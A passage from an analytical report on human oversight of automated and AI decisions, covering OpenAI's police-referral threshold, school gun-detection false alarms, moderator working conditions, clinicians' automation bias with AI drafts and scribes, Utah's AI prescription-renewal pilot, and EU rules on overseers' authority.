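OpenAI's caution reflected a concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm campaigning over the case. The problem could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that software flags 10,000 accounts for violent content and ten of the users are planning an attack. If reviewers refer nine of those ten and wrongly refer 5% of the others, police receive about 509 referrals, of which nine are correct. A higher threshold for referral would spare many harmless people a visit but miss more attackers.

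Reviewers could do better on both counts if they knew more, such as whether the user has access to guns or has threatened someone before. Police may have those records, while an AI company has mainly the chats. This is a strong reason to let companies consult a specialist police unit about doubtful cases before anyone sends officers to a home. Doing so would reduce privacy, because the unit would learn about many people who were only writing fiction or venting.

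The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Company representatives then met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting "disappointing". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. This implies that OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referral, or at least applies it differently. It does not show that a referral would have prevented the attack, because that would have depended on what the police did with the information.

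In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Fortune (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and that he had earlier argued for a national threshold for such reports. A national rule would stop each company from setting its own standard, but reviewers would still have to judge whether a particular chat met the threshold. The rule would also need to specify whether a manager could overrule them.

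### Weapon alarms in schools

Some schools use software that searches camera footage for guns, and people check each alarm. These reviewers have much less time than OpenAI's staff did, because an attacker may already be on the grounds.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's detection software flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert told BBC News that its own review team had verified the image before passing it to the school district's safety staff. The district's staff found no weapon and cancelled the alert, but the principal had apparently missed the cancellation and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old before finding that he was unarmed.

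In this case, one reviewer confirmed a false alarm and others caught the mistake. Their correct decision did not protect the student because it did not reach the person who was about to act. Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended. That may be true of having people check a doubtful image, but the process as a whole ended with police pointing guns at a child.

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, sent an alert about a student who was carrying a clarinet. ZeroEyes staff check images before they notify a school. The company argued that sending the alert was better than holding it back. That is reasonable when an image is ambiguous, because many people could die if a gun is missed. But an armed response can also kill someone, so a false alarm is much more serious than the few minutes lost in an airport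 bag search.

The Florida reviewers needed a better view of the object, perhaps from earlier footage or a second camera. In Baltimore County, the software could have sent the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and required the principal to acknowledge it. Staff could also check an alert's current status just before calling the police. Like other incident reports, these cases don't show how often reviewers make mistakes.

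### Quotas, speed and turnover

Moderators often have seconds to decide. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), an investigation for The Verge, described a moderator for a Facebook contractor in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. The accuracy target was 95%, and a moderator who reviewed 400 posts a day with exactly 95% accuracy would make 20 wrong decisions a day.

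A quota can discourage escalation if a moderator must stop to explain a doubtful case while other posts wait. An accuracy score that rewards agreement with an auditor can have a similar effect, because the moderator's safest choice is the one the auditor is likely to make. Both effects are plausible, but Newton's account cannot show how much accuracy would improve if moderators had more time. A randomised trial like the one suggested for caseworkers could measure that, if auditors checked decisions without knowing each moderator's quota.

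Moderators may also leave before they gain much experience. In X's older report, about a third had been in their current role for less than a year. This is not a turnover rate, because some may have been new because X was hiring or had moved them from another role. Still, it means many of the people deciding whether to escalate a case had seen few similar ones in that role.

### Psychological injury

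Some moderators watch killings, torture and child abuse at work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators involved in a lawsuit over their work. These diagnoses are serious evidence of harm to those individuals, but the cases cannot show how common such harm is, because people who sue are more likely to be ill than their colleagues.

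In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-Being*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Those who saw distressing material more often had more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. The researchers surveyed moderators only once, so they could not track changes from before people started the job. They also could not include people who had already left, some of whom may have left because they were ill.

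There is less direct evidence that injury makes moderators less accurate. Distress could make a moderator look away too soon or approve posts to get through the queue, and a moderator who leaves takes their knowledge of slang and past cases with them. A company could investigate this by comparing moderators' audited error rates with their exposure to graphic material, as long as it did not use the results to punish people who were struggling.

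Meta requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions and access to help at any hour. X offers sessions with mental health professionals. Neither company's account includes results for moderators' health. In the survey by Spence and colleagues, the link between exposure and distress was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and received feedback on the importance of their work. This suggests that isolating moderators and setting quotas without feedback are poor choices, though a survey cannot prove that better support caused the difference.

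Experiments support changing how images appear on reviewers' screens. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested such changes with reviewers doing real work at Google. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let people reveal parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced their emotional exposure without making them slower or less accurate. The experiment used online workers for short sessions, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts through months of full-time moderation.

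Showing each person fewer graphic items should also help, and software can do this by recognising copies of images that people have already judged. Meta's plan to automate repetitive reviews could therefore spare moderators some of the worst material. But if the company then gives the remaining staff an unbroken queue of new and disturbing cases, each of them may see more of this material than before.

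## Clinicians who sign off AI output

Clinicians sign the AI output they approve, whereas platforms seldom attach a moderator's name to a decision. Clinicians also have years of training in the subject. Even so, in some experiments they missed most of the errors. One reason is that they often have little to compare the output with, or no time to compare it.

### What the clinician can check

When an AI drafts a reply to a patient or a note of a visit, the clinician can check the draft against the patient's record or their own memory of the conversation. A missing symptom is harder to notice than a wrong dose, because the dose is on the page to be checked. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half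 editing.

A radiologist reviewing an image that AI has already marked is in a better position to check the AI's work, because the whole image is on the screen. But a proper check means reading all of it, including the parts the AI left unmarked, and this takes about as long as reading it without AI. The hospital saves time only if the radiologist relies on the marks or fewer radiologists read each image.

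The hardest output to verify is a recommendation from a system that dealt with the patient directly. The doctor can read the transcript and judge whether the recommendation follows from the patient's answers, but can't tell from it whether those answers were accurate or whether the patient looked ill. Calling the patient would help, but would use up much of the time the system saved.

### Drafted replies to patients

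Some hospitals use software that drafts replies to messages patients send through an online portal. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice mistakes in such drafts. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each error remained in the reply the doctor sent.

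On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They therefore edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would overestimate how much its doctors were checking.

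Nine in ten of the doctors called the AI drafts trustworthy, and three-quarters called them safe to use. This was a small study in one hospital system, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive their replies. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the results do not show how many errors they would have made writing from scratch. Still, a more realistic test would have to find a far lower miss rate for it to be acceptable.

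In ordinary practice, clinicians ignore most drafts, which gives patients some protection from errors in them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the AI had raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so clinicians had more text to look through.

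Careful checking also reduces the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used, and objective time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system, reports that mistakes in the drafts can slow doctors down. Managers who reward the fastest users of the tool may therefore favor the clinicians who check least.

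The way doctors correct AI drafts can also affect effort and accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts by hand, and told the AI what to change in others. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors, probably because the AI can change more than the doctor asked for. The doctor would then have to reread the whole answer. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice, which a doctor at the clinic is well placed to do.

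A second AI system could check drafts before they reach the doctor. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared doctors with two versions of an automated checker on the same 100 drafts. The doctors flagged errors in 57 drafts, and the automated checkers flagged 43 and 36. The doctors could be wrong, and some of the errors they flagged were breaches of clinic procedure, so 57% is not necessarily the share of drafts that would harm someone. These doctors were looking for errors, while Biro's were trying to get through an inbox, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

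### Errors that stay in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a patient's visit and draft the note that the doctor signs. Some of their mistakes are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic that uses a scribe in Dutch, reports that the software changed the stomach medicine pantoprazole to "plantenzorg" (plant care). Another draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. A cardiologist could easily miss this mistake because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

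Omissions are even easier to overlook. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six products it tested. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of a patient who mentions breathlessness. If the draft leaves this out and the doctor signs it, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. Later notes, referrals and other AI tools can then repeat the omission.

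Little research measures how many errors remain after a doctor signs a note. Sorin and Klang complain that evaluations concentrate on the first draft. The best available figure is for notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of these notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore work very well, but the result may not apply to AI scribes. Speech recognition is meant to write down every word, whereas a scribe selects and summarises, so a scribe's errors are more likely to be omissions.

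*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a 2024 pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, just under 5%, for omissions, invented content and other errors, and judged how much harm each error could have done if left uncorrected. This is an easy way to learn about a scribe's faults, but it cannot count the errors doctors miss, which matter most here, because a doctor who fails to notice an omission will rate the draft as complete.

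Doctors cannot catch some errors in the notes they sign. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in which the interpreter garbled the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language heard the same wrong version and has no reason to object. The scribe did not cause the original mistake, and the doctor would probably have written the same thing without AI, but the doctor's signature does not protect against the error.

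A hospital could measure the errors left in signed notes by keeping recordings of a random sample of visits, with the patients' consent, and having a second clinician compare each recording with the note. Each comparison might take as long as the visit itself, but checking a few hundred visits would give a far better estimate than asking doctors to report the errors they had noticed.

### Mammograms, with wrong advice and in real screening

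In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

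| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the right rating less than half the time, so a hospital could not rely on seniority alone as a safeguard.

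*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a larger benefit from experience. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions, but they produced only 30 of these readings in each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Readers can also examine and dismiss a false mark, whereas a wrong overall rating gives them no specific spot to check.

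Evidence from real screening is much more favourable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

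The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or usual screening, according to HealthDay (2026). The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which ecancer describes as a 12% reduction. But with about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual method, and on that question the result is reassuring.

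Firmer evidence shows that the AI group did better at the screening itself. Standard reading detected 73.8% of the cancers, and AI-supported reading detected a significantly higher share. Specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly got a negative result, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. With AI, the radiologists therefore found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and they did less reading.

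Part of the reason AI misled radiologists so badly in one study and helped them in the other is how often its advice was wrong. In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62% of the time overall. If only 2% had been wrong and their automation bias had been the same, they would have been right about 78% of the time.

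The studies also made different comparisons. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct AI suggestions with wrong ones, so their figures do not show whether radiologists would have done better without AI. MASAI compared screening with and without AI, and its result is an average over a very large number of ordinary cases. Some women in the AI group may have had a cancer missed because a radiologist trusted the software, but the average would still improve if the AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to miss.

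MASAI's workflow also gave some protection. A second radiologist read any scan that the software scored as suspicious, whereas each reader in the experiment worked alone. The risk is that the software scores a cancer as low risk, because then only one radiologist reads the scan. The trial indicates that such cases did not outweigh the benefit.

Test sets also differ from screening in their proportion of cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of which came from women with cancer. The figures above imply a little under seven cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's standard group. Results from a test set may not apply to screening, where nearly every image is normal.

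A health service can reasonably cite the MASAI trial as a reason to adopt the same arrangement, but the trial is poor evidence for asking one radiologist to confirm the AI's conclusion on every scan. It also does not show that the radiologists were good at correcting the software, because it measured how the whole arrangement performed.

### Doctors who oversee a diagnostic system

Google researchers have designed a new supervising role for doctors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which an AI called g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or personal advice. A separate program checks each reply for prohibited advice. g-AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a doctor reviews both at a convenient time.

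The doctor's screen shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Ten doctors helped design the screen. Unlike reviewers in many of the jobs in earlier sections, the doctor can see the original evidence beside the summary and has a real alternative to approving.

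The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions, as did a group of early-career doctors. More experienced doctors supervised g-AMIE and both groups. Independent doctors judged that g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and that the final decisions after review were better too. Supervision took less time than full consultations had in an earlier study.

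These results are promising, but they are stronger evidence about the AI's drafts than about the doctors' checking. Final decisions can improve because the drafts are better, even if the reviewer catches no more errors than before. The human interviewers also worked under restrictions designed for an AI, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. One note shown in the paper did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, so a reviewer would have had to supply that from their own knowledge.

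Giving doctors more evidence to check can make them easier to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study then looked at cases where the doctor and the AI had disagreed.

| Situation | Without a supporting source | With a supporting source |
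|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switches to the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor keeps their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors were much more willing to accept the AI's answer when a source seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was correct. The doctors rated the sources' support themselves, so some may have seen support because the AI had already persuaded them. Even so, hospitals should not assume that adding references to AI output will stop doctors from accepting wrong answers, because references that help a critical reader can also reassure a doctor who is ready to agree.

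### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle, and the software checks a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or prescribe a controlled drug. It refers the patient to a doctor if the case is unusual or the information conflicts.

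Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors' review becomes lighter over time.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

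Other accounts give different numbers. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement lists nine classes, so on that reading doctors would review 2,250 decisions in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. These differences are large, so Utah should state publicly which figures are correct.

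If the agreement's figure of 250 patients applies, it would be weak evidence for relaxing review. The list has 192 medicines, so the first phase would average little more than one patient for each. The list includes vitamins, but also drugs with which a mistake could be very serious, such as blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Even if doctors found no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%. Requiring a minimum number of reviews for each of the riskier drugs would be more informative than a single total.

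The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, was not consulted before the pilot's launch. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension, and the board complained that it had heard of the agreement too late (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That argument depends on the reviews being effective, which Utah had not tested.

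In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons were overly cautious.

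The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disagreements went to a second doctor, who could turn them into agreements. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 91% that the first approved, but none reviewed them. A fair comparison would also send a random sample of those approvals to a second doctor.

The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, though Utah has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is a sensible benchmark for a task on which good doctors differ, but agreement would also be high if the doctors and the AI all approved almost everything.

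The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at most. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

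Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This is a reasonable response to needless escalations, but it would change the system that the doctors had reviewed. The new version would approve some cases that the old one would have sent to a doctor, and those cases have the least evidence behind them. The count of reviewed patients should restart after any such change, at least for the kinds of case it affects.

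The reviewing doctor also has limited information. Utah considered making the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing medical record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The pharmacy database can confirm a dose, but a record from the patient's own clinic might contain a recent kidney test or a doctor's plan to stop the drug. The presentation to the board lists better requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

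In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The published results therefore describe the AI working with a doctor's approval, not alone. Utah has also widened the experiment, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

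If the pilot reaches its third phase, the doctors' job will change from sign-off to something close to auditing. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were seriously wrong, reviewers who sampled 5% to 10% would expect to see at most one of the ten, possibly after the patient had started taking the tablets. Pharmacists can still send any renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor, but a pharmacist may not know about a new diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention to the AI.

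### When a signature is a check

A signature is a check only if the clinician could have found the error and would then have refused to sign. In Biro's study, at least one doctor corrected each kind of mistake that most of the others let through, which shows that being able to find an error is not enough. The doctor working through an interpreter lacks that ability, because no amount of care would reveal what the patient really said. In both cases the signature shows the patient who is responsible, but it does little to make the note or message correct.

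Being responsible for a note may still lead a doctor to read it more carefully, though none of these studies tested that. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states the usual rule: "The clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed." The rule assigns blame, but it does not give the clinician the 4.5 minutes, the recording or the patient's full record. Where a hospital provides none of these, the signature is close to the batch approvals that Cigna's doctors reportedly gave.

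Hospitals could test whether doctors catch AI errors before signing off by planting some, as airports do with fake threats. They could put an invented patient's message in a doctor's inbox with a faulty draft reply, then intercept whatever the doctor sends. Including invented messages with correct drafts would also show how often doctors make needless or harmful changes. Radiologists could record their own opinion on a random sample of images before they see the AI's marks, which would show how often the marks lead them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

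Utah could do the same while doctors still approve every renewal, by adding invented requests that a doctor should refuse, such as a renewal for a patient who has just started a drug that interacts dangerously with the old one. To test the reviewers, each invented request would have to show the AI wrongly recommending renewal. If the doctors refused nearly all of them, their 91% agreement with the AI would be good evidence that the real renewals were appropriate. The state would learn that its first phase had not tested the AI's safety, and that it had no basis for moving to the second, if the doctors approved most of them.

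## Authority to overrule and responsibility for errors

During the period when Utah's doctors review every renewal, they can refuse any that the AI recommends. The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge account could only raise their concerns with managers. Both groups checked cases that a machine had passed to them, but only the doctors could decide the outcome. A supervisor without that power gives little protection and may still take the blame for a mistake.

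### Four tests of authority

A supervisor has effective authority over an automated decision if:

- they can see the problem in time to act;
- they have the technical means to stop or change the decision;
- they may use those means without asking permission;
- nobody punishes them for doing so.

Failing any one of these tests can make passing the others useless. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group that had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Even if its members had found faults, they could not have corrected the grades.

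Punishment is the hardest of the four to check because it need not involve a threat. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory overrule the software, but careful reviewers would have missed their performance targets. According to the EDPS, those targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, which is partly why many staff processed notices without a proper review.

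The EDPS uses a slightly different list, from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. It includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the supervisor is trying to reduce the risk to the people affected. Intentions affect how supervisors use their authority, but not whether they have it. Employers need to distinguish between the two, because ethics training will not enable a clerk to override a decision if their manager forbids it.

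Authority also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Swedish caseworkers could depart from most of the algorithm's recommendations, and on average they made the results worse.

### The clerk and the safety driver

The Polish job-centre clerks and the Uber safety driver in Tempe both let a machine's mistakes stand, but for almost opposite reasons.

| Test | Job-centre clerk in Poland | Safety driver in Tempe |
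|---|---|---|
| Can see the problem in time | Partly: clerks interviewed each person but had little time | Yes, if watching the road |
| Has the technical means | Yes: clerks could change the profile | Yes: a steering wheel and brakes |
| Needs no permission | Depended on the office | Yes: taking over was the job |
| Faces no punishment | Doubtful: clerks feared repercussions | Yes, as far as is known |

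The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks had a formal right to override the system but lacked clear guidance on when to use it. The ministry could have encouraged overrides by telling managers that it expected some corrections and by asking offices that made almost none to explain why.

Uber's safety driver had all the authority she needed to overrule the car. It is less clear whether she could have seen the problem in time. The hazard was visible, but Uber relied on one person to keep watch for hours. A fair test is whether an ordinary person would notice the problem on an ordinary shift, and Uber's design was poor by that standard.

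### What European law requires

Three EU laws set out what supervisors need or when a decision needs one.

| Law | Main duty | When it applies | Protects supervisors from punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must make high-risk systems possible to oversee | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using those systems must assign suitable people to oversee them | Same dates | No |
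| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits significant decisions made without human involvement | Since May 2018 | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Platforms must employ competent overseers who can override decisions | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes |

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the company that builds a high-risk system. The company must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities.

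Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover the supervisor's ability to see a problem, the means to act on it and, at least in principle, permission to do so. Neither article stops an employer from punishing a supervisor for overriding the system. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a caseworker who overrules a score is not reporting a breach.

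These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many systems will have longer to comply. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep selling the same model of hiring software for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. That power does not extend to Article 26, so the duty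 to assign suitable people would remain. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate vehicle rules.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

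Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that official guidance stops employers from getting round the word "solely" by adding a symbolic reviewer who approves everything. The reviewer must have both the power and the competence to change the decision. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority added that reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The EU's Court of Justice had already gone further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when the lender's staff formally decide.

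The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. The people who oversee these companies' automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the company has two weeks to reply in writing.

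Of the three laws, only this directive covers all four tests, though an overseer might still struggle to prove why they lost their job. If a platform worker presents facts suggesting that the company dismissed them for using their rights, the company must prove it had another reason. That rule applies to people who do platform work and may not cover the employee who reviews their accounts. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law, so an overseer's protection depends on what each country has adopted.

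### How the Amsterdam court judged Uber's reviewers

Before the directive existed, four Uber drivers used the GDPR to challenge the company's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

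In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted a review by two Uber employees as meaningful human intervention. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* notes that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Because they followed the same protocols, this requirement may be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had decided to deactivate three of the four drivers solely by automated means. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no example of the risk team in Kraków, Poland, contacting a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and then using the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation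 permanent.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court looked for evidence that the reviewers had influenced the outcome, and Uber had not provided enough. It did not decide whether they had been right about the fraud. Interviewing the driver is a sensible sign to look for, because the driver may have information that the software lacks. But it is not conclusive, because an interviewer may already have made up their mind, and a reviewer with good trip records could do a careful job without calling anyone. Uber could have made a stronger case with records of drivers the software had flagged but the team had cleared, and the reasons for clearing them.

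The ruling also gives drivers less information when a person is involved. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic covers only fully automated decisions, so the three drivers won access to that information and the fourth did not. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and points out that Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020. The criticism is persuasive, because a driver whose interviewer relied heavily on a fraud score needs to know how the software produced it, just as the other three did.

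The dispute continued after the drivers won in court. ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber did not comply with the order to explain its decisions against two of them. In October 2023 the district court imposed the €584,000 penalty, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

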